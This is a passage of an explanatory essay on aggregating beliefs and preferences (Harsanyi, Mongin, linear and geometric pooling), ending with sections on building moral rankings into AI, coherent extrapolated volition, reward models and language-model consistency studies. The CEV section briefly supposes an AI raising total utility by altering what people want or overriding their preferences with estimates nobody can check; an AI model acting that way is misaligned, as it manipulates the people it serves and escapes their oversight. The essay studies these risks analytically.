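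Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, proves a general result of this kind for a broad class of rankings. The class includes many of the current alternatives to expected utility, such as cautious rules that consider several probability functions at once. If people's preferences are diverse enough, and society follows the strict Pareto principle and a strong form of dominance, everyone must maximise expected utility with the same probabilities. Relaxing the sure-thing principle for individuals therefore makes the problem worse, because society can't meet these conditions when cautious people reject the principle, even if their beliefs are identical, whereas with expected utility maximisers it fails only when their beliefs differ.

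Another possibility is to drop state independence, the requirement that outcomes be ranked the same way in every state. The ministry could then accept the earlier sum as it stands, and give Ada more weight than Ben if the virus is stable but less if it mutates. Mongin shows that such a ranking always exists and respects every unanimous preference. State independence is also doubtful in some cases. Mongin and Pivato point out that if climate change destroyed nearly all life on earth, an observer might no longer care how income was distributed.

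However, that is a reason to care less about a distribution in a ruined world, whereas the ministry's weights change only because of what people predicted. If the virus mutates, the ministry favours Ben over Ada because he thought a mutation more likely than she did.

The ranking also doesn't determine how likely the ministry thinks a mutation is. For a stable virus, the ranking uses 0.6U_A + 0.4U_B. We can write this as a probability of 0.5 multiplied by 1.2U_A + 0.8U_B, or as a probability of 0.8 multiplied by 0.75U_A + 0.5U_B, if we adjust the terms for a mutation to match. Both versions rank every act the same way. Mongin and Pivato write that this solution "throws the baby out with the bathwater". The economists Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi studied it in 2006 and, like Mongin, finally argued against it.

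We can restore the probabilities by collecting more information. Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed asking what a person would prefer if the states had some other, specified probabilities. We can use the answers to work out how much the person values each outcome in each state, and then what probabilities they actually assign to the states. But Mongin proves that the conflict with the Pareto principle then returns wherever people's utilities are diverse enough. Some also doubt that people can say what they would prefer if their beliefs were different.

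### Averaging everyone's probabilities

If we keep the axioms, we have to weaken the ex ante Pareto principle. Gilboa and colleagues restrict it to acts whose outcomes depend only on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. If everyone is indifferent between two such acts, society must be indifferent too. The restricted principle doesn't apply to the duel, the scheme or the choice between policies X and Y, but it still applies to every case that Harsanyi had in mind.

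They prove that a social ranking based on expected utility meets this condition if and only if two things are true:

- The social utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones, apart from a constant.
- The social probability of any event is a weighted sum of the individual probabilities, with weights that add up to 1.

The result about utility is Harsanyi's theorem again. The result about probability is more surprising, because the principle applies only where people agree but determines how to combine their beliefs where they disagree. The proof starts with an event that everyone thinks has a probability of one half. Everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if the event occurs and winning the same prize if it does not, so society must be indifferent too, and its probability for the event must also be one half. Savage's axioms guarantee that one can divide the states very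 finely, so there are enough events of this kind that society's probability for every other event must be a weighted sum of individuals' probabilities.

Combining beliefs in this way is called linear pooling. In the duel, equal weights give each man a 50 per cent chance of winning. The average utility of either result is −2, so society ranks the duel below no duel. For the medicine, the ministry assigns a probability of 0.5 to a mutation and chooses Y because the total under Y is 12 in both states, compared with 10 under X.

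The weight given to a person's beliefs need not equal the weight given to their utility. A ministry could therefore rely mainly on a virologist's view of the virus without giving the virologist's welfare extra weight. The theorem does not determine either set of weights, and even ruling out negative weights requires further conditions. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, obtains equal weights by adding conditions on how the social ranking changes when people's preferences do. Under these conditions, the ministry must average people's probabilities equally, scale each person's utility from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, and add up the utilities.

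But people may assign the same probability to an event because they have different information. Mongin and Pivato give a numerical example, which we can set in a town where one of three wells is contaminated. At first, Ada and Ben both give the west well a probability of 0.49, the middle well 0.02 and the east well 0.49. Then, without telling each other, Ada does a reliable test that rules out the east well and Ben does one that rules out the west well.

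| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada after her test | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Ben after his test | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

The ministry can close either the two outer wells or the middle one. If it closes the contaminated well, Ada and Ben each have a utility of 100, and otherwise each has 0. They agree that there is a 96 per cent chance that the contaminated well is one of the outer two. The restricted Pareto principle therefore applies and requires the ministry to close the outer wells. The average probabilities support the same choice. Yet the two tests together show that the middle well is contaminated.

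Ada and Ben would both change their minds if they compared notes, so the ministry would do well to insist that they exchange evidence before it applies the principle, though the principle does not require this. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, add that the ministry needs no exchange in a case like this. It has to know people's probabilities to apply the restricted principle, and it can already tell from the two zeros what each test ruled out.

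### Multiplying probabilities instead

Dietrich's rule, which allows a group to revise its beliefs consistently, also solves the problem of the wells. For two people with equal weights, it multiplies the probabilities that they give to each state, takes the square root, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is geometric pooling. In general, with belief weights β_A and β_B that add up to 1, the social probability of a state s is proportional to

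p_A(s)^β_A × p_B(s)^β_B.

Ada gives the east well a probability of 0, and Ben gives the west well 0, so both products are 0. Only the middle well remains, so its probability is 1.

The rule also helps the ministry that abandoned its plan to use the vaccine because it had averaged its two advisers' probabilities. Pooling those probabilities geometrically gives about 0.425 for a stable virus, 0.15 for a slight mutation and 0.425 for a severe one. If a test rules out a severe mutation, the probability of a stable virus should rise to 0.425 ÷ 0.575, or about 0.74. Pooling the advisers' revised probabilities, 0.89 and 0.5, in the same way also gives 0.74. The vaccine is the better policy only if this probability is above 0.8, so the ministry plans a quarantine on Monday and still orders one on Friday.

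Dietrich proves that, when there are at least three states, this is the only way to combine beliefs that meets three conditions. The group must revise its ranking correctly when everyone learns something, its ranking must change continuously with individual rankings, and the group must be indifferent between two options when everyone is indifferent between them and has the same beliefs about everything. Utilities still combine as a weighted sum.

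The last of these conditions is much weaker than the restricted Pareto principle. Dietrich defends the change with an example about Britain's membership of the European Union. A group may agree that leaving would harm the economy, but some members believe this because they think government advisers said so and were right, while others believe it because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. The restricted principle would treat their agreement as genuine, although it depends on conflicting beliefs about what the advisers said and whether they were right.

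Geometric pooling has drawbacks too. Both advisers gave a slight mutation a probability of 0.1, but the ministry gives it 0.15. The ministry therefore prefers a bet that pays a prize if there is a slight mutation to a roulette bet with a one-in-ten chance of the same prize, although both advisers are indifferent between the two.

The results also depend on how finely we divide the states. If we merge the two kinds of mutation into a single state, the advisers' probabilities for a stable virus are still 0.8 and 0.1, but the ministry's falls from 0.425 to 0.4. A linear average is 0.45 in both cases. Dietrich replies that an ideally rational group would work with the most detailed states from the start, and that in practice people's own probabilities often change when someone points out new distinctions. The second reply shows that no rule is perfectly stable, but geometric pooling still adds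 extra instability.

Neither method deals well with evidence that only shifts the odds. Suppose Ada and Ben both start with a probability of 0.5 that the virus is stable, and each then sees a separate, independent test that raises their probability to 0.8. The two tests together support a probability of about 0.94, but both kinds of average give 0.8. A ministry that wants the right answer needs to know people's evidence as well as their conclusions.

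### Separating beliefs from values

Pivato and Tchouante conclude that a single theorem should not determine both how to combine people's beliefs and how to combine their utilities. The first depends on who has which evidence, while the second is an ethical question. They therefore look for a Pareto principle that constrains only the social utility function.

One proposal restricts the Pareto principle to events whose probabilities almost everyone must agree on, whatever else they believe. Suppose Ada expects a temperature of about 12 degrees at noon tomorrow, while Ben expects about 20. Both will still think the sixth decimal digit of the temperature is about equally likely to be odd or even. As long as their beliefs are spread smoothly over the possible temperatures, their probabilities get closer to one half for later digits. A policy whose outcome depends on whether such a digit is odd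 or even is therefore nearly the same lottery for both of them. If everyone prefers one such policy to another however late the digit, the social ranking must not consistently reverse that preference.

Given a few technical conditions, this principle holds if and only if the social utility function is a weighted sum of the individual utility functions, with no negative weights. The ministry can choose its probability for a mutation on other grounds, such as by asking virologists. The well tests do not create a problem either, because learning which well is safe does not change anyone's probabilities for the far digits of a temperature.

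Pivato and Tchouante have a separate principle for beliefs, which applies to policies with only two possible outcomes when everyone agrees which outcome is better. If all the rankings follow expected utility, the principle leads back to linear pooling. Closing the outer wells and closing the middle one are policies of this sort, so the principle gives the wrong answer there. Keeping the two principles separate lets the ministry accept the one about utilities and reject the one about beliefs.

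Philosophers who state the Pareto principle in terms of what is better for people can separate the questions more directly. Mongin stresses that people can prefer what is worse for them, as when a smoker prefers not to quit. If the ministry uses the same probabilities to judge what is better for Ada and for Ben, their disagreement about the virus does not matter. With a probability of 0.5 for each state, X has an expected utility of 5 for each patient and Y has 6, so Y is better for both, and Harsanyi's theorem applies without conflict. Mongin's impossibility theorem is therefore a much bigger problem for rankings that defer to people's preferences than for a moral theory that ranks prospects by how good they are for people. Such a theory still needs an account of whose probabilities, or whose evidence, to use.

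### When an outcome is itself a gamble

A ministry evaluates policies ex post if it uses its own probabilities for the states but accepts people's utilities for the outcomes without adjustment. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse object to ex post egalitarians that a supposed outcome may itself be a gamble. Their objection is just as strong here, because people's utilities for such an outcome depend on their beliefs about how it will turn out.

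For example, suppose the ministry must choose between a new hospital and a new clinic. Ada and Ben each give the hospital a utility of 6 and the clinic 5.5, so the ministry ranks the hospital higher, by 12 to 11. It then discovers that the hospital will benefit only one of them, giving 10 to Ada if the virus is stable or to Ben if it mutates. Their 6s were expected utilities, because each of them assigns a probability of 0.6 to the outcome that benefits them. Using its own probability of 0.5, the ministry values the hospital at 10 and now ranks the clinic higher. Later it learns that the clinic's benefits also depend on the virus, with 9 for the person who benefits and 0.25 for the other. Each patient again assigns a probability of 0.6 to being the one who benefits, so their 5.5s were also expected utilities (0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 0.25). The ministry's value for the clinic falls to 9.25, and it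 ranks the hospital higher again. Neither patient's preference has changed, so an ex ante ranking would have favoured the hospital throughout.

The ministry can reply, as Fleurbaey can, that it learned something each time, because it had treated the 6s as settled amounts of welfare when they were partly predictions. If it had described the states as fully as Savage's theory requires, it would have had nothing left to learn. But no actual ministry has such descriptions, so its decision will depend on where it stops adding detail. Mongin and Pivato suggest that if ex ante evaluation eventually prevails despite its faults, it will be because there is no genuine ex post alternative.

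### Social rankings that follow every unanimous preference

Some economists keep the ex ante Pareto principle in full and give up the assumption that society satisfies Savage's axioms. Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*, calls this the Pareto approach and contrasts it with the Savage approach, which keeps the axioms and restricts the Pareto principle. He accepts that the principle is problematic when people really disagree about the facts, but doubts that Savage's probabilities always measure what people believe.

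His example comes from a discussion between Savage and Robert Aumann about a man whose wife is gravely ill. The man may think she will probably die, yet give little weight to what he would have if she did, because he would not enjoy life without her. Savage's method would then yield a low probability of her death. The same problem could arise with Ada and Ben. Suppose both think the virus is equally likely to mutate or stay stable, but benefits matter 1.5 times as much to Ada if it is stable as if it mutates, and the reverse is true for Ben. Their rankings of acts will be exactly those of two people with opposite beliefs, but they do not disagree about the facts, and policy X really is better for both of them. The ministry cannot tell from the rankings alone whether Ada and Ben differ in their beliefs or in how much benefits matter to them, so it needs other evidence before it dismisses their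 agreement as spurious.

Sprumont's simplest rule sets the utility of each person's worst outcome at 0 and multiplies people's expected utilities. With 0 as the worst outcome for both patients, X scores 36 and Y scores 25, so the ministry follows the patients. The rule does not require anyone to identify a person's best possible outcome, which can be hard. Suppose one group of patients has disease A, another has disease B, and doctors might develop a good or an excellent treatment for either. If we set each group's best outcome at 1 and add the utilities, a good treatment for A may tie with a good treatment for B. If researchers then discover that an excellent treatment for B is impossible, the good one becomes the best available and counts for twice as much, so B's treatment now ranks higher. Under the product rule, changing the scale multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking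 does not change.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Collective decisions under uncertainty*, also assume that individuals satisfy Savage's axioms but that society may not. They put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculate each person's expected utility using that person's own probabilities. The ministry then considers one or more sets of weights and values each policy at the lowest weighted sum of expected utilities that any set gives. With only one set, the rule is utilitarian. If every possible set is allowed, the rule values each policy at the lowest expected utility that anyone has under it.

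Suppose Ada's weight can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, Ben gets the rest, and the best possible outcome for each patient is 11. Giving Ada the medicine for certain, with no extra benefit, has a value of 0.3 × 10/11, or about 0.27. A toss that both regard as fair has a value of 0.45, so the rule favours equal chances, as Diamond did. Policy X has a value of 0.55 and Policy Y has a value of 0.45.

Kurata and Nakamura derive the rule from the Pareto principle and conditions that include a mild preference for fair tosses, so X's higher ranking follows from these assumptions. But the rule also ranks the outcome of Y above the outcome of X in each state, by 0.36 to 0.27. The ministry must therefore choose X even though it knows it will later judge that Y would have been better, whatever the virus does.

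## A moral theory as the preferences of a machine

A moral theory does not make choices, so the practical arguments for the axioms do not apply to it directly. They would apply if someone built the theory into a machine. Suppose the ministry commissions a program that ranks policies by a moral theory and carries out whichever one comes top. One argument from such cases, familiar in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), runs as follows:

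1. A moral theory ranks prospects from better to worse.
2. Engineers could build a machine that always chooses the prospect the theory ranks highest.
3. The theory's ranking would then be the machine's preferences.
4. An agent's preferences ought to satisfy the rationality axioms.
5. So the theory's ranking ought to satisfy them.

Giving a machine a moral theory as its preferences answers Buchanan's complaint that societies do not choose, because the machine does choose. It also makes inconsistency more dangerous. A hospital official who follows a cyclic theory will probably notice after a few rounds that Ben keeps losing welfare while the ward returns to the same regime, but a machine guided only by the theory has no reason to stop. An official can also use common sense where the theory leaves options unranked, whereas a programmer has to decide in advance what the machine will do in those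 cases.

*Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* treats the need to state ethics formally for a machine as an advantage, because it forces us to discard many intuitions that make a coherent ethics difficult. But an intuition that is hard to program may still be correct. If Diamond was right that a fair chance is worth something, a machine that ignores whether people had a fair chance has the wrong preferences, even if they are coherent.

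The argument also assumes that the theory supplies all of the machine's goals. Engineers could instead use a theory to restrict a machine with a narrower task. For example, a program that schedules surgeries might have to obey a few moral rules and refer the case to a doctor whenever the rules conflict. The theory's ranking would then not be the machine's preferences, so it could stay incomplete.

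The last step infers a defect in the theory from a defect in the machine. But a theory can imply that nobody should program it directly into a machine. If a machine with a cyclic ranking would reduce Ben's welfare by ninety units, and this loss is bad according to the theory, then the theory may imply that designers should build a different machine. The argument therefore gives designers a reason to want consistent machines, but it does not prove that an inconsistent theory is false.

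A machine can satisfy the axioms without containing a utility function. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, points out that the VNM theorem concerns only behaviour. A machine that follows a list of rules satisfies the axioms if its choices fit some utility function. Rounding errors can cause a machine that calculates utilities to violate them.

### An AI that serves everyone

Harsanyi's theorem narrows down what such a machine could prefer if it is supposed to act for everyone. Alex Mennen applied it to a proposal known as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), on which a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully. In *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post, Mennen makes three assumptions:

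- Every person's preferences satisfy the VNM axioms, and so do the AI's.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the AI.
- There is at least one pair of options, C and D, such that everyone prefers C to D.

It follows that the AI maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of people's utilities.

Harsanyi assumed Pareto indifference, which Mennen derives. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, and everyone prefers C to D. Then everyone prefers a lottery that gives a small chance of C and otherwise A to one that gives the same chance of D and otherwise B, so the AI must prefer it too. This holds however small the chance is, so by continuity the AI cannot prefer B to A. Pairing C with B and D with A shows in the same way that it cannot prefer A to B.

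Mennen concludes that any other design could lead the AI to make a choice that is worse for everyone. One appealing alternative gives people more say over matters that affect them more. In an example adapted from the discussion of the post, Ada and Ben both value a cure for breast cancer more than a cure for prostate cancer. Ben is more likely to get prostate cancer and Ada breast cancer, so the AI counts Ben's utility twice for the prostate cure and Ada's twice for the breast cure.

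| Cure | Ada's utility | Ben's utility | Equal weights | Weights that depend on the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 10 | 100 | 110 | 10 + 200 = 210 |
| Breast cancer | 15 | 150 | 165 | 30 + 150 = 180 |

The AI chooses the prostate cure, although Ada and Ben both prefer the other one.

Several participants objected to the assumption that the AI satisfies the axioms. One imagined two agents. The first gets a utility of 1 if at least 90 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips, and the second gets 1 if at least 90 per cent becomes staples. Otherwise they get 0. Without the AI they would fight, each with a 30 per cent chance of winning. If the AI is certain to make paperclips, the second agent's expected utility falls from 0.3 to 0, so that agent has a reason to sabotage the project. A coin toss between paperclips and staples gives each agent 0.5. An AI that must leave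 nobody worse off in expectation therefore has to rank the toss above both of its possible results, which violates independence. The case resembles Diamond's, but the reason for the toss is that people can refuse to cooperate, whether or not fairness matters in itself.

One solution is to toss the coin first and give the AI a utility function that depends on the result, so that the AI satisfies every axiom. The participant who raised the problem found this unsatisfying, because the two agents would have to work out the compromise themselves and the AI would only carry it out. That may be all they need from the AI, but its preferences are then not a ranking that the two agents share.

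Mennen also suggested a way to defend the weighted sum without assuming that the AI satisfies the axioms. Suppose the AI is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or a choice between B and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's utility | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben's utility | 4 | 1 | 0 |

An AI that protects the worst-off person chooses B in both cases, so Ada and Ben each expect 1. An AI that adds up utilities chooses A in the first case and C in the second, so each expects 2. Before they know which choice will arise, both prefer the second design. This is close to Nisan's argument about plans, whose weakness was that a ministry may have to justify its choice to Ben after the facts are known. The argument is stronger for a machine because its designers must settle its rule in advance. Still, if the first choice arises, Ada gets 0 and can point out that the other design would have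 given her 1.

None of this determines the weights. Some participants worried about a "utility monster", a being that gets far more utility from resources than anyone else. Mennen replied that designers can multiply the monster's utilities by a small number. This works because the unit of a VNM scale is arbitrary, but for the same reason, an AI that devotes nearly everything to the monster and an AI that nearly ignores it are both consistent with the theorem.

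People's concern for one another creates a further difficulty. In another of Mennen's examples, one person, say Ben, cares only about himself, so his utility is his own welfare. Another, Ada, cares equally about both of them, so her utility is half his welfare plus half her own. Their utilities add up to 1.5 times Ben's welfare plus 0.5 times Ada's, so Ada counts for a third as much as Ben because she cares about him. Hänni suggests accepting the Pareto premise only when people's preferences are entirely about their own welfare. Designers would then have to separate people's self-interest from the rest of what they want, and people's choices alone do not reveal that distinction.

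### Whose preferences, and at what time

Mennen assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences, and said so after a participant pointed out that the argument depends on it. Suppose instead that the AI maximises the total utility of whoever is alive, with each person's utility on a scale from 0 to 1. It could raise the total by giving Ben what he wants or by altering him so that he wants what he already has. People would also have an incentive to increase their influence by having many children who share their values, or by killing people who do not.

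Fixing the population removes the AI's incentive to change it, but someone has to choose the date on which it is fixed. If the AI serves everyone who is alive when it starts, people can still gain by changing the population shortly beforehand. Mennen considered a date that had already passed, and another participant suggested including everyone who has ever lived. The theorem applies to any of these groups, but its guarantee covers only the people in the group. The AI considers anyone born later only as far as the people in the group care about them.

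Mennen was less worried about disagreements over facts. The AI could estimate probabilities better than people do and then follow the preferences they would have if they accepted its estimates. This avoids Mongin's impossibility theorem, since everyone's utilities are combined with the same probabilities. It also allows the AI to override preferences that everyone actually has. That seems right in the case of the two duellists, who each expect to win. It is more troubling if the AI's estimates are wrong and nobody can check them.

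### Whether a capable machine must satisfy the axioms

Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to satisfy the axioms even if nobody designs them to. They argue that an agent that does not act as if maximising expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. They think a sufficiently advanced AI would avoid such strategies and would therefore act as if maximising expected utility.

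The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the first premise in *There are no coherence theorems*. Many writers base the premise on "coherence theorems", but Thornley argues that no theorem supports it. The VNM theorem and Savage's theorem establish which rankings correspond to expected utility and have nothing to do with losses. Another well-known result is that someone with incoherent probabilities will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but this restricts beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem connects expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

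The remaining argument is the money pump, which relies on assumptions about how agents choose. The ministry that switched from a hospice to a school, and then to a slightly worse hospice, had incomplete preferences, and its choices left Ben worse off with no compensating benefit. Thornley proposes a policy that prevents this, under which an agent never chooses an option it ranks below one it has already turned down.

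The policy also protects the machine in the longer series of four offers, where a cautious ministry accepted a loss at the start to avoid risking a different one. A machine that has refused the school when it came without a loss will not later accept it with one. It will keep the original hospice, and since it can predict this, it has no reason to accept a loss as a precaution.

Thornley proves that the policy never forces a machine to choose an option it ranks lower, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the machine turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy would force a worse choice only if it ruled out B for being worse than A and so required C, which is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and a machine that can look ahead would not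 have turned down A when both later options were worse.

Gustafsson objected that having made a plan of this kind gives an agent no reason to keep to it. That objection is about what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI is a prediction. Designers can build the policy in, and the machine would have no motive to abandon it, because keeping to it never means giving up an option the machine ranks higher. The policy makes the machine's behaviour harder to describe, however, because no single ranking of outcomes predicts all its choices. Whether it will accept the slightly worse hospice depends on whether anyone offered it the better one earlier.

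Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, continuity and independence all assume completeness, so they do not apply to agents with incomplete preferences. This claim seems too strong for cycles. A machine with the hospital official's cyclic ranking can end up worse off in the same way, even if it cannot compare a hospice with a school. Thornley's own policy also relies on transitive strict preferences. For independence, designers could follow Machina and build a machine that takes past risks into account, so that its later choices match its earlier plans.

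Satisfying all the axioms would also rule out some moral theories. Suppose a machine values every additional happy life equally, without limit. A gamble creates 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The expected number of lives is infinite, so the machine ranks the gamble above any finite number of lives. A second gamble creates one more life than the first whatever happens, so it is better by statewise dominance. But the first gamble is better than every possible result of the second. Savage's seventh axiom, which covers acts with infinitely many possible outcomes, then implies that the first gamble is at least as good as the second, which contradicts the second being better.

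The machine can avoid this only if its utility function has an upper limit, so that additional lives eventually add almost nothing to its utility. A total utilitarian who rejects such a limit must deny that the axioms extend to infinite gambles, and the machine would then need another rule for those gambles.

### Building uncertainty into the machine's objectives

Other theorems suggest that no complete ranking would be acceptable. In 2019 Peter Eckersley drew this conclusion for AI in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, using results by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. The numbers below illustrate how the four conditions in one of these results conflict.

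| Populations | Comparison | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1,000 people at welfare 100. B: 1,000 people at 101. | B is better than A | If two populations are equally large and have no inequality, the one where everyone is better off is better. |
| C: 1,000 people at 102 and a million at 1. | C is at least as good as B | Making everyone better off and adding lives worth living does not make things worse. |
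| D: 1,001,000 people at 3. | D is at least as good as C | Equality at a low level is at least as good as inequality if enough people are at the bottom. |
| A and D again. | A is at least as good as D | Some population with very good lives is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living. |

The first three comparisons imply that D is better than A, which contradicts the fourth. Every complete and transitive ranking must therefore violate at least one condition. Eckersley thought this mattered for systems that allocate medical care, assess criminal defendants or control weapons. Since people disagree about which condition to give up, Eckersley considered it irresponsible to program a machine to reject a particular one, and proposed making the machine's objectives uncertain instead.

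One version lets the machine leave some pairs unranked. Eckersley proves that it must then leave at least two of the four comparisons unranked. If it left only A and D unranked, the other three comparisons would still imply that D is better, so that pair would be ranked too.

The other version assigns probabilities to different complete rankings, so the machine might assign a 70 per cent probability to one outcome being better than another. Each ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities that each condition is violated must add up to at least 100 per cent. At least one condition must therefore have a probability of 25 per cent or more of being violated.

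A machine with uncertain objectives still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, or look for an option that is clearly better, but regards none of these as ideal. Choosing whichever option is more likely to be better does not work in general. Suppose the machine assigns a probability of one third to each of Ada's, Ben's and Cleo's rankings of the three policies. Whichever policy it picks, another is more likely than not to be better, so the majority cycle that arose among three people also arises within a single agent.

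A moral parliament is another way to handle uncertainty between theories. It gives each theory delegates in proportion to its probability and lets them bargain and vote. Participants in the discussion of Mennen's post expected a parliament to violate the VNM axioms, but saw an advantage in that it doesn't require translating every theory into a utility function. Eckersley doubted that a parliament escapes the impossibility theorems, because it still needs some exchange rate between the theories.

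In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly to the use of preferences in AI design. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that AI systems should follow the preferences of one or more people. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values. For example, Ada's ranking may place the hospice above the school without recording whether she thinks the dying have a right to comfort or just finds the building attractive. A machine that learned only the ranking might go wrong in a new choice where her reason did not apply. The objection would remain even if Ada's preferences satisfied every axiom, because the ranking would still omit her reasons.

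*Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent* (Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues, 2026) argues that even consistency is only a default for language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. It distinguishes six kinds of moral consistency and claims that a model can justifiably breach each of them, as long as it is open about its reasons. Broome would probably say that many of these cases are consistent once the outcomes are described more fully.

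### Feedback from many people

Developers of language models rarely program a moral theory directly. They commonly show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a second model, the reward model, that gives every answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Eckersley pointed out that learning from people does not avoid the impossibility theorems, because the result is still a complete ranking and the people who give the feedback are drawn to the same conflicting principles.

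The method also combines different people's preferences, although developers may not think of the result as a social ranking. Suppose five people compare policies in pairs. Three rank the vaccine first, the quarantine second and the travel ban last. The other two rank the quarantine first, the travel ban second and the vaccine last.

| Policy | Wins against the vaccine | Wins against the quarantine | Wins against the travel ban | Total wins |
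|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Quarantine | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| Travel ban | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

The usual reward model assumes that people choose the higher-scoring option more often when the gap between the two scores is larger. If every pair appears equally often, the best fit ranks the policies by their total wins, so the quarantine comes first. This ranking is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, a connection that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell made in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

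If the developers had left out the travel ban, the vaccine would have won by three votes to two. Whether the vaccine ranks above the quarantine therefore depends on a third policy that nobody ranks first, which violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Here the developers influence the result by choosing which answers to show people.

With the cyclic rankings of Ada, Ben and Cleo, every policy wins three comparisons, so all three get the same score. The reward model is transitive, but it replaces three two-to-one majorities with a three-way tie. It would give the same scores if everyone had been indifferent and answered at random. Eckersley made a similar complaint about systems that treat a person torn between two values as having no preference.

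### How consistent language models are

Researchers have begun to test whether language models' choices fit a single ranking. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers. They reported that larger models' preferences were more coherent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses the same general procedure on seven models, with choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting, and the lowest figure for any model on any topic was 88.9 per cent. However, the paper's main finding is a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

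Results for economic choices are similar. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models score from 0.957 to a perfect 1 on transitivity, and most score nearly perfectly on completeness. High completeness scores are weak evidence that the models satisfy the axiom, because a model that has to name one of two options will almost always name one. To detect a gap in its preferences, an experimenter would have to improve one option slightly and check whether the model's choices change. The models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different condition from VNM independence.

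The results are much less orderly when moral principles conflict. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. Comparing every principle with every other takes 21 questions. The researchers asked these questions with six sets of descriptions, from the most to the least severe, and in both orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets of answers across the five models. They did not sample answers but read off the probability that a model gave to each option. They then applied three tests:

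| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking predicts the more probable answer to every question | 36 |
| One ranking predicts every answer, each with a probability of at least 90 per cent | 8 |
| A random mixture of several transitive rankings could produce the probabilities | 13 |

A model that answered at random would pass the first test about once in 416 attempts, because only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of answers are transitive. The models' answers therefore have a good deal of structure, but some of it may have nothing to do with morality. For example, a model that always picked the first description could pass the test perfectly if the principles always appeared in the same order. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking or how the answers failed to form one. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the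 worst violation in one order and as the second least serious in the other.

These results are compatible with the high accuracy in the other studies. A utility function that predicts 94 per cent of answers misses, on average, more than one in a set of 21, and one answer out of place can create a cycle. Averaging also hides inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all twelve sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious. For three of these four models, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

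The experiment used models from early 2026 and earlier, without the step-by-step reasoning that many models now do before they answer. Such reasoning might make their answers more consistent. The experiment also involved no lotteries, so it did not test independence or continuity. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) sets out all four VNM axioms as criteria for language models, which is closer to what the argument about programming a moral theory would require.

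An AI that acts for people also needs consistent estimates of what they want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgements about a person's preferences, such as how much the person would pay, in examples involving flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function came close to reproducing the answers. Mennen's theorem starts from a utility function for each person, so an AI that relied on judgements like these would lack consistent utility functions to add up.
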